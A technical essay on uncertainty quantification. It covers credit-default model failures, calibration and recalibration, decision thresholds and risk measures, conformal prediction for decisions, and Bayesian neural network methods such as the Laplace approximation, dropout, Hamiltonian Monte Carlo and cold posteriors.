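Lenders' behaviour can also change the default risk associated with a given credit score. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a logistic regression to subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) issued from 1997 to 2000. It predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did, even though house prices were still rising. Lenders had begun to sell most of these loans to investors, who saw credit scores but not a loan officer's impression of whether the applicant's job was secure. Lenders therefore had less reason to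 collect such information, and borrowers with the same score became riskier.

*Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) shows that the problem also occurred outside the housing boom and in more complex models. A logistic regression fitted to mortgages issued in 2006 underpredicted defaults on those issued in 2007 by 37% for purchases and 52% for refinancing. Even when given the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, it underpredicted them by 12% and 32%. A similar model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42% and 52%. Random forests, flexible models that combine many decision trees, typically did worse. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic regressions more stable but hardly helped the random forests.

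### Checks and repairs

A *posterior predictive check* tests for misspecification by comparing the real data with many data sets simulated from the fitted model. In the straight-line example with 10,000 cases, about 1,000 have inputs below 0.1. In the simulated data, the average deviation of these cases from the line would be within about 0.01 of zero, but in the real data it is 0.12, so the check reveals the error.

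However, the result depends on what the modeller compares. If the check only counted how many outcomes fall within the 95% interval, the line would pass, because overall about 95% of them do. The modeller also can't test the model in regions without data, or against a future that differs from the past. The errors of the mortgage regulator's model were fairly small from 2002 to 2006 and became dramatic only when the housing bust began.

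*Prior sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. It is useful when data are scarce, as with the lender who had seen only 20 loans. But with 10,000 cases, every reasonable prior on the two coefficients gives nearly the same wrong line, so the answer looks robust. Modellers can also vary the model, and adding a squared term would solve the problem here. That works only if somebody thinks of the right alternative, and Jewson notes that formal analyses of this kind are rare.

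*Tempering* gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta)$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the lender's 200 repaid loans count as 100. Under the Beta(1,49) prior, this raises the estimated default rate from 0.4% to 0.67% and its 95% upper bound from 1.2% to 2.0%. The adjustment is crude but sensible if defaults are correlated.

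*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) makes a case for tempering with a simulation in which the true mean of $y$ is zero everywhere. Half the points have ordinary noise, and the other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The model allows polynomials of up to degree 50 but assumes the same noise at every input. After 100 points, standard Bayesian averaging fits a wiggly curve and predicts badly, although the model contains the correct flat line. In related experiments with no limit on complexity, the posterior moved to ever more complex models as data accumulated, so it did not settle on the least bad one. The paper's method, SafeBayes, chooses the tempering parameter $\eta$ by testing how well the posterior from earlier cases predicts later ones. It chose about 0.4 and predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to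 find out whether such failures occur with real data.

Tempering can't fix the straight-line model's overconfidence. At $\eta=0.5$, the interval at $x=0$ widens only from ±0.005 to ±0.007. For the interval to reach the true value, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.0009, which would make 10,000 cases count as nine. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated, all powers in a fixed range give almost identical predictions, so tempering doesn't correct the miscalibration that comes from a wrong model. The 2025 work on predictively oriented posteriors proposes a more radical change, which is to score the averaged prediction instead of each parameter value separately. When the model is wrong, this posterior can stay spread out however much data arrive, but there is no simple rule for updating it with one more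 case.

The remaining option is *recalibration* on held-out data, meaning cases the model was not fitted to. Melev and Kauermann widen the model's intervals until 90% of the outcomes in these cases fall inside. In their simulation, this restored 90% coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. It also worked when they left out a variable with a coefficient of 1, but not when the coefficient was 3, partly because the outcomes lay so far out in the predictive distribution that the samples drawn from it never reached them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) describes a stricter version that uses conformal prediction to guarantee a Bayesian forecast's average coverage with a finite number of cases.

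Recalibration can make an interval's coverage right on average but leave it wrong at particular inputs. On held-out data, the straight line's 95% interval already contains about 95% of outcomes, so recalibration would not change it, and its coverage at $x=0$ would stay at 78%. The held-out cases must also resemble future ones. Kiefer and Mayock's logistic regression for 2006 predicted exactly the right number of defaults for that year's loans, as such a model always does on the data used to fit it. Recalibrating it on held-out 2006 loans would have changed little, and it would still have missed more than a third of the defaults on purchase loans issued in 2007.

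## What does a risk-averse decision need from a prediction?

A wrong probability does harm only if it leads to a worse decision, and that depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. A false alarm (treating a healthy patient) costs 1 unit, and a missed case costs 19. If the risk of disease is $p$, treating has an expected cost of $1-p$ and waiting has an expected cost of $19p$. Treating is therefore cheaper when

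$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{missed case}}}=\frac{1}{1+19}=5\%.$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) attributes this threshold to Elkan, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that Pauker and Kassirer had independently introduced similar reasoning to medicine. The same formula gives the lender's break-even point of just under 4%, where refusing a good borrower costs $400 and accepting a bad one costs $10,000.

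Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 8%. The doctor waits, and the expected loss is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 per patient. Treating them would have given an expected loss of 0.92, so the error adds 0.60 per patient. If the model had predicted 6%, the doctor would have treated them and the error would have added nothing. Predicting 30% when the true risk is 80% would also do no harm here, because both figures are above the threshold.

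A model that ranks patients perfectly by risk can still cause this loss, so *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that the threshold requires calibrated probabilities. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that if a doctor sees only the output of a calibrated model, no rule does better on average than treating that output as the true probability. The expected cost that the doctor calculates then equals the average cost in practice. With the miscalibrated 2%, the doctor would expect a cost of 0.38 per patient, a quarter of the real figure.

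### A single decision

For a single decision, someone who maximises expected utility needs only the posterior predictive. How its uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts makes no difference. For an action $a$ with utility $u(a,y)$, averaging over the parameters and then over the outcomes gives the same result as averaging over the predictive distribution directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\theta}[u(a,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid D)}[u(a,y)]$$

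Two patients each have a 6% risk. The first has a common condition, and the estimate comes from thousands of records. The second has a rare variant, and the doctor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 11%. The expected loss from waiting is 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 for the first patient. For the second, it is either 0.19 or 2.09, which averages 1.14. The expected loss from treating is 0.94 for both, so the doctor should treat both.

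Ordinary risk aversion doesn't change this. Economists usually model it with a utility function in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so a large loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. That changes $u$, but the equation holds for any $u$.

Epistemic uncertainty still affects the predictive probability itself, which is why the Bayesian lender with 200 repaid loans estimated a default risk of 0.4% rather than zero.

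### Many decisions that share one error

The split starts to matter when several outcomes depend on the same unknown. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. The first is certainty that it lands heads two-thirds of the time. The second is that it has either two heads, with probability 2/3, or two tails, with probability 1/3. Under both beliefs, the next toss has a 1/3 chance of tails. But the chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second.

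The difference can change a decision even when nobody is risk-averse. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films out of four and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user is equally likely to be either of two types. One film almost certainly pleases the first type and almost never pleases the second, and another film does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing the user. The other two films have a 62% chance each. Choosing the films with the best individual chances leaves about a 13% risk that the user likes neither, while choosing the two 50% films leaves almost none.

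A lender faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans with a default rate of 2%, and the defaults are independent once the rate is fixed. If the lender knows the rate, the number of defaults has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=4.4$. If the rate is itself uncertain, with a mean $\mu$ of 2% and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one percentage point, the variance for $n$ loans is

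$$n\mu(1-\mu)+n(n-1)\sigma^2=19.6+99.9=119.5,$$

and the standard deviation is 10.9. Each loan still has a 2% chance of default.

Making more loans does not remove the second term. With 100,000 loans, the share that defaults has a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points if the default rate is known, but about one percentage point with the uncertain rate. The larger figure does not shrink as loans are added because an error in the estimated rate affects every loan.

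Expected calibration error and the Brier score can't detect this problem because they assess each prediction separately. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) therefore scored deep-learning methods on predictions of ten labels at once and found clear differences between the methods.

Uncertainty about the default rate has much the same effect as correlation between borrowers. In the example, it is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.5% between any two defaults. *Model Risk in Credit Portfolio Models* (2021) shows that a bank can include this uncertainty in a standard portfolio model by raising the correlation, and that its effect is much larger when defaults are rare. Real borrowers also share an economy, so their defaults cluster in bad times. In simulations of 1,000 loans with a 2% default risk, *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) found that how they cluster mattered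 more than uncertainty about the parameters within each model.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two common measures describe the bad end of such a distribution. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the loss that the lender has a 99% chance of not exceeding. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional or average value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

For the 1,000 loans of $10,000, each earning $400 if the borrower repays, the expected profit is $192,000 whether or not the lender knows the default rate. The table uses a Beta distribution for the uncertain rate.

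| | Known rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of defaults | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| Chance that the batch loses money | 0.009% | 6.4% |
| Defaults not exceeded with 99% probability | 31 | 53 |
| Result with that many defaults | $77,600 gain | $151,200 loss |
| Average defaults in the worst 1% of cases | 32.7 | 59.9 |
| Average result in those cases | $60,000 gain | $223,000 loss |

With the uncertain rate, the value at risk is a loss of $151,200 and the expected shortfall is $223,000. A lender that ignored this uncertainty would expect to make a profit even in a very bad year and might hold no capital against a loss.

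Value at risk limits how often a large loss occurs, but not how large it is. Suppose a loan earns $400 if the borrower repays and loses $10,000 if the borrower defaults, which has a probability of 2%. The 95% value at risk is a gain of $400, because the probability of default is below 5%, and it would still be a gain of $400 if a default cost $1 million. Expected shortfall includes the default because it averages over the worst 5% of cases. These are the 2% in which the borrower defaults and another 3% in which the borrower repays, so the average loss is (0.02 × $10,000 − 0.03 × $400)/0.05 = $3,760.

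Simeone also interprets expected shortfall at the 95% level as the highest expected loss that an adversary could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20. Here the adversary would raise the default risk from 2% to 40%, which again gives an expected loss of $3,760. A lender who plans for the expected shortfall is therefore also protected on average if the model has underestimated the default risk by a factor of up to 20.

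### More data or a second opinion

Both patients have a 6% risk and the doctor treats both, but should ask for more information only about the one with the rare variant. Suppose the doctor could learn from another hospital's records whether the rare variant carries a risk of 1% or 11%. At 1% the doctor would wait, with an expected loss of 0.19, and at 11% the doctor would treat, with an expected loss of 0.89. The average is 0.54, compared with 0.94 without the records, so the records are worth up to 0.40 per patient. More records on the common condition would not change the decision to treat the other patient.

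Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose measuring uncertainty this way, as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss. Both patients start with an uncertainty of 0.94, of which 0.40 is reducible for the rare variant and none for the common condition. The measure depends on the decision. If the rare variant's risk could only be 5.5% or 6.5%, the doctor would treat in either case, so the reducible part would be zero even though the doctor doesn't know the true rate.

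Engineers make a similar distinction. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) recommends that analysts sometimes average over aleatoric uncertainty and study only how the decision depends on epistemic quantities, such as the water level a levee can withstand.

Referring a case to a person is like buying information, and Simeone treats it as one more action with its own cost. If a specialist charges 0.20 and can tell which risk applies to the rare variant, a referral saves 0.20 on average. If the specialist knows no more than the model about the common condition, referring a patient who has it wastes 0.20. A rule that refers every patient with a predicted risk near 5% would refer both. The model's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty isn't enough to decide whom to refer either, because a specialist who examines the patient may learn something that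 wasn't in the model's inputs.

### Unknown odds

Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. It can change even a single decision. If a patient has a known risk of 4%, and the expected loss is 0.76 from waiting and 0.96 from treating, the doctor waits. For another patient, the risk is either 1% or 7%, with an average of 4%. A doctor who judges each option by its worse case compares a loss of 1.33 from waiting (at 7%) with 0.99 from treating (at 1%), and treats.

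Someone who maximises expected utility regards this as a mistake, because the predictive probability is 4% for both patients. But that figure depends on giving equal weight to 1% and 7%. If nobody can defend those weights, it is reasonable to consider the whole range.

In a version of this approach that Simeone describes, the decision-maker forms a set of probability distributions close to the frequencies in the data, and chooses the action with the best expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. If the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the true expected utility is guaranteed to fall below the calculated figure at most 5% of the time. By contrast, an estimate taken directly from the data is too high about half the time.

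This protection can make decisions very cautious. For a lender with 1,000 past loans and 20 defaults, the simplest formula in Simeone's notes gives a set that extends to a default rate of 6.7%. The lender would therefore refuse every applicant, whereas it would lend if it used the ordinary 95% interval, which ends at 3.1%. At the same observed default rate, the lender would need about 6,400 past loans before it could lend under this rule. Simeone notes that a set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence is the least conservative choice in large samples.

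### Calibrated probabilities or prediction sets

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask which form of prediction suits which decision-maker. For those who maximise expected utility, earlier work had already given the answer, which is calibrated probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues study those who instead want the highest level of utility that they can guarantee with a probability of $1-\alpha$. This is value at risk, stated in terms of utility instead of loss. They prove two main results:

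- Suppose the decision-maker knows only that the prediction sets contain the true outcome with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below 0.5. The best rule is then to choose the action whose worst result within the set is highest. "Best" means that no other rule offers a higher average guarantee under the least favourable distribution of the data.
- With well-designed sets, this worst-case rule achieves the same average guarantee as a decision-maker who knows the full distribution.

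The second result is surprising, since a set contains much less information than a distribution. It can be explained with a single case. Suppose an action yields a utility of at least 60 with a probability of 95%. The outcomes in which it does so form a set with that probability, and the worst utility in the set is at least 60. Every guarantee therefore corresponds to a set. Conversely, if a set has a probability of at least 95%, the action is guaranteed to yield at least the worst utility in that set with at least 95% probability.

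In the following example, a patient has no disease, a mild disease or a severe one. The numbers under each outcome are utilities.

| Action | None (90%) | Mild (7%) | Severe (3%) | Expected utility | 85% guarantee | 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 60 | 0 | 94.2 | 100 | 60 |
| Treat | 85 | 85 | 80 | 84.85 | 85 | 85 |

Sending the patient home maximises expected utility. It is also the best choice under an 85% guarantee, because "no disease" has a probability of 90% and so is enough to form the set on its own. For a 95% guarantee, the set must also include the mild disease. Within that set, the utility is at worst 60 for sending the patient home and 85 for treating, so the doctor treats.

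The best prediction set depends on the utilities, so a set designed for one hospital's treatment decision may be a poor guide to another decision. A calibrated distribution can serve many decision-makers with different utilities. But conformal prediction can guarantee the average coverage of sets even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, pneumonia, a lung opacity or none of these. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. With the help of AI, they gave each action a utility from 0 to 10 for each condition. For a healthy patient, no action scored 10 and testing 4. For a patient with COVID-19, no action scored 0, testing 8 and quarantine 10.

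A policy that maximised expected utility with calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the new method reduced that share to under 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%.

The utility table helps to explain the first policy's failures. For a patient who either is healthy or has COVID-19, it gives testing a higher expected utility than no action only when the risk of COVID-19 exceeds 6/14, or 43%. Few doctors would require so high a risk before testing. The policy followed the table, so the experiment is weak evidence against maximising expected utility with realistic utilities.

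*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) reran the experiment with losses ten times as large for the most serious mistakes. With these losses, the same threshold falls to about 6%. Kiyani and colleagues' method now became much worse as $\alpha$ increased, and its average losses were much higher than those of the policy that maximised expected utility.

The worst-case rule is flawed because it ignores every outcome outside the prediction set. In the example with three outcomes, suppose that sending home a patient with the severe disease has a utility of −1,000 instead of 0. The expected utility of sending the patient home falls to 64.2, which is now lower than that of treatment. The 85% guarantee is still 100, so the worst-case rule still selects sending the patient home, although it is meant to be risk-averse.

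Wang and Dobriban correct this by minimising

$$\ell_{\text{in}}+\alpha\,\max(0,\;\ell_{\text{out}}-\ell_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are an action's worst losses inside and outside the set. If loss is 100 minus utility and $\alpha$ is 0.15, sending the patient home scores 0.15 × 1,100 = 165 and treating scores 15.75, so the doctor treats. With the original utilities, sending the patient home scores 15 and remains the better choice. In the rerun with higher penalties, this rule almost eliminated the critical mistakes, and its average loss nearly matched that of the policy that maximised expected utility.

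A 95% guarantee over 1,000 patients allows 50 failures. If 100 of those patients have surgery, all 50 failures could be among them, and the guarantee would then fail for half of the surgery patients. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives a separate guarantee for each action. On the X-rays, with $\alpha$ at 0.05, the original method never chose quarantine, while the new one chose it for 2.72% of patients and made fewer critical errors, though its guaranteed utility was slightly lower.

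The prediction sets in that test contained an average of 3.25 of the four diagnoses with the original method and 3.37 with the new one. They were useful for choosing among the listed actions, but a doctor would learn little from them about what was wrong with the patient. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such sets also don't quantify risk. A doctor who wants to consider something missing from the utility table, such as a patient's fear of hospitals, would still need the probabilities.

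## Can neural networks be made Bayesian?

A *Bayesian neural network* has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The prior is most often an independent normal distribution with mean zero for every weight, and the posterior predictive is approximately an average over $S$ sets of weights drawn from the posterior:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta_s)$$

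Ordinary training with weight decay finds the peak of the same posterior, because the penalty on large weights acts as a normal prior. The prediction at the peak can be very different from the average prediction over the posterior. In the lender's tiny network, the data on past borrowers contain no information about the weight $w$, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the peak is at $w=0$, which gives a default risk of 99.99% for an applicant with debts of ten times their income. Averaging over the posterior gives about 89%.

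With one unknown weight this is easy. With millions, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and every practical method replaces it with something simpler.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the weights of a network that somebody has already trained.

1. Train the network as usual, with weight decay, and keep the weights.
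2. Measure how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from these values. The result is a table of curvatures, $H$, which plays the role of the information matrix in a logistic regression.
3. Add the curvature of the prior, $1/\sigma_0^2$ for each weight, and invert the sum to get the covariance, $\Sigma=(H+I/\sigma_0^2)^{-1}$.
4. Draw sets of weights from this normal distribution and average their predictions.

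$H$ alone has no inverse, so classical standard errors cannot be computed from it, but adding the prior's term makes the matrix invertible. In a direction that the data do not constrain, the variance equals the prior's variance.

The full table is too big for most networks. The memory it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, and the time to invert it grows with the cube (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*). For a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. Most users therefore keep only the diagonal, which takes one more pass through the training data, or apply the method to the last layer alone.

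Even the full version describes only one peak of the posterior and assumes that the peak has the shape of a normal distribution. The diagonal version also ignores correlations between weights. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9, this shrinks the standard deviation of each to 44% of the correct value.

### Variational inference

Variational inference also usually ends with a normal distribution, but it learns the widths during training.

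1. Give every weight its own normal distribution, with an adjustable mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw one set of weights from these distributions and compute the loss on a batch of training cases.
3. Shift the means and standard deviations to lower the expected loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. This is the sum that the exact posterior minimises.
4. After training, draw many sets of weights and average their predictions.

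Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, draw 50 sets of weights for each prediction. The method doubles the number of parameters to learn and requires training the network again from the start. It generally settles on one peak of the distribution over weights, and if each weight has a separate distribution, it ignores correlations between weights, as the diagonal Laplace approximation does.

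Duffield and colleagues compared the methods on a network with 2.7 million weights that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Variational inference could give a much lower test loss than the single trained network. A simple Laplace approximation did badly, but it improved when they replaced the network's output with a linear approximation around the trained weights. This suggests that part of the problem was that the method sampled weights for which the network no longer worked.

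### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a common way to limit overfitting. At each training step it switches off a random share of the network's units, say 20% or 50%. People normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same case through the network perhaps 50 times with different units switched off, and treats the spread of the answers as uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training for this, but each prediction takes 50 times as much computation.

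Gal and Ghahramani linked dropout to variational inference in 2016, but the family of distributions is unusual. In a model with one weight, dropout switches that weight between zero and a single other value, however much data there is. In larger networks, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that epistemic uncertainty from dropout usually falls along a regular curve as the training set grows. However, epistemic uncertainty rose with the size of a ResNet under a variational method but not under dropout, and they suspect a limitation of dropout itself.

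### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses the slope of the posterior to move further than the Metropolis algorithm can with its small random changes. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which probable weights lie in the valleys.

1. Give the particle a push in a random direction.
2. Follow its path in many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set at each one.
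3. Accept or reject the end point with a probability that corrects for the errors of the small steps.
4. Record the weights and push again.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape and, given enough time, samples from the exact distribution, but it is very slow. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer ResNet and about 41,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using 512 of Google's neural-network chips. Each recorded set of weights took 70,248 steps. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred. The researchers meant it as a scientific tool, not a method for practitioners.

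Even then, some individual weights clearly had not converged, although about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test for whether separate sampling runs agree.

*Stochastic-gradient* versions need much less computation because they estimate the slope from a small batch of cases and usually skip the accept-or-reject stage. They also add random noise to each step. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, but the samples have some bias.

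### What a little Bayes does far from the data

ReLU networks become almost certain of one outcome as an input moves away from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that with two outcomes, a normal distribution over the weights generally stops the confidence short of 100%. If the score for a case has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is approximately

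$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

Far from the data, the score's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance. The standard deviation does so because the distance multiplies the uncertainty in the slope. The two growth rates cancel, so $z$ levels off.

In this example, the score equals the slope times the distance, and the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The third column of the table shows the effect. The last column is for a later fix.

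| Distance | Single network | Uncertain slope | With extra cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% | 93% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 62% |

The limit of 96% comes from the approximate formula. The exact average tends to 97.7%, which is the probability that the slope is positive.

Kristiadi and colleagues also showed that treating only the last layer this way is enough. The rest of the network then acts as a fixed calculation that feeds a Bayesian logistic regression. A last layer with 500 weights needs a table of only 250,000 entries. The method works on a network that is already in use and, with their formula, doesn't change which of two outcomes comes out as more likely.

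Still, 96% is far from the 50% that would mean "don't know", and a lender with no borrowers near that distance has no reason to be so sure. The limit would fall to 55% only if the slope's standard deviation were about eight times its mean. A wider prior helps, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also lowers confidence on familiar cases. More data from the familiar range makes the overconfidence worse. If it cuts the slope's standard deviation to 0.1, the limit is back above 99.99%, although the lender has learned nothing about distant applicants. Bayesian linear regression has the same flaw.

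The same three researchers describe a fix in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). A finite ReLU network has a limited number of bends. Beyond the last one its output is a straight line, whose variance grows only with the square of the distance from the data. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLUs, with bends that continue indefinitely. Its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation grows faster than the mean and $z$ falls back towards zero. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a variance of 0.01 times the cubed distance. Confidence eventually returns to 50%, or to an equal share for each outcome if there are more than two.

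The repair needs no retraining. But the modeller chooses how fast the extra variance grows, and in the table the confidence is still 81% at a distance of 100.

### Cold posteriors

We can learn little about ordinary test cases from a theorem about extreme distances, and the early evidence on those cases was embarrassing for Bayesian neural networks. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) noted that after years of work on better approximations, nobody had publicised an industrial use of these networks. They suspected that the problem lay in the posterior itself, not just in the approximations to it.

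They raised the posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ this is the true posterior. At $T=0.1$ it counts every training case ten times and sharpens the prior to match. (Temperature scaling instead changes the scores of a network that is already trained.) Wenzel and colleagues sampled from such posteriors for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a network that classifies film reviews. In both cases the true posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way, and "cold" posteriors with $T$ well below 1 predicted better. On CIFAR-10 the improvement lasted down to $T=0.0001$ and appeared in the Brier score and the expected calibration error as well as in accuracy.

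The effect had gone unnoticed in earlier work. Several teams had sampled at low temperatures, at least one of them because of a programming mistake. Users of variational inference had often multiplied the Kullback–Leibler term by a half, a tenth or much less, which also gives the data extra weight. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that worked well at $T=1$.

This is awkward for the Bayesian case because, if the prior and likelihood are right, no other way of using the data predicts better on average than the true posterior. So something was wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling. If the prior or likelihood was wrong, a more accurate approximation would only be closer to a bad posterior. The direction was also odd, because Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method protects against a wrong model by giving the data *less* weight.

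A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got a different result from a sampling run that used a very large amount of computation. At $T=1$, their Bayesian networks had higher accuracy and lower test loss than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. Calibration error was similar across the methods, though the single network had the highest. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without *data augmentation*, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Data augmentation trains the network on mirrored and shifted copies of each photograph. These copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood still counts each photograph only once.

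That turned out not to be the whole story:

- *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with any one of the three factors in its title. Curation matters because people who assemble image collections tend to drop pictures with disputed labels, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes.
- *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation can account for only part of the effect.
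- Duffield and colleagues found a strong effect for normal approximations and a very mild one for sampling, which puts much of the blame on crude approximations.
- *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) includes a proof by Zhang, Wu and colleagues that the effect can't occur unless the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data less well than it could.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. Augmentation, curation, a poor prior and a crude approximation can all leave the posterior too spread out over weights that fit badly, and cooling concentrates it. But anyone who chooses $T$ on held-out data is tuning the posterior much as others tune a softmax temperature, and can no longer say that the uncertainty follows from assumptions stated beforehand.

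### Accurate posteriors on unfamiliar inputs

The same sampling run also revealed a surprising weakness of the Bayesian networks under *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not, as when a camera lens gets dirty. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested their networks on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the most accurate approximation of the posterior was the least robust of the methods they compared, in both accuracy and test loss. Under heavy distortion, a single ordinary network performed better.

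Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the Bayesian average was right on 44% of heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. On clean photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over five percentage points.

Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. These pixels have the value zero, so the weights attached to them never affect the fit, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. Each network sampled from the posterior therefore has random weights there, while ordinary training with weight decay pushes them to zero. If noise then lights up the corners, it has no effect on the ordinary network, but the sampled networks multiply it by random numbers. The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of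 the inputs is constant in the training data, which is common in images even when no pixel is always black.

A lender could run into this problem by adding one field to its application form. Suppose the field is a box for borrowers who have used a government payment holiday, and no past borrower had used one. An applicant whose risk would otherwise be 2% (a score of −3.9) ticks the box. With weight decay, the box has a weight of zero, so the risk stays at 2% and the lender accepts. With a normal prior of standard deviation 2 on that weight, the average risk rises to about 7% and the lender refuses. The records support neither figure. The ordinary model in effect treats any input absent from its training data as irrelevant, which is right for noise in the corner of a picture but may be quite wrong for a payment holiday.

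So the failure is partly due to the prior. On familiar data the prior hardly mattered. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried three shapes of prior on the film reviews, accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. The prior matters a great deal where the data provide no information, which is where people want help from a Bayesian model. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This improved robustness, but it also assumes that such directions are unimportant.

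Accurate posteriors did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, here the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 posterior scored 0.88, an ensemble of ordinary networks scored 0.85, and a specialised detector with no posterior over the weights scored 0.99.

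### The case for sampling in 2026

*Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that much of this history is out of date. Older samplers needed 10 or 100 times as much computation as training. Newer ones start from networks that ordinary training has already brought to a good region, run several chains in parallel, and add roughly as much time as the training took. In a small test on predicting aircraft wing noise, one such chain predicted as well as 35 separately trained networks and took less time.

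Their main evidence is a table of results from other work. Lower values are better in the loss and calibration rows, and higher values are better for accuracy and AUROC.

| Network | Sampled weights | Measure | Comparison | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
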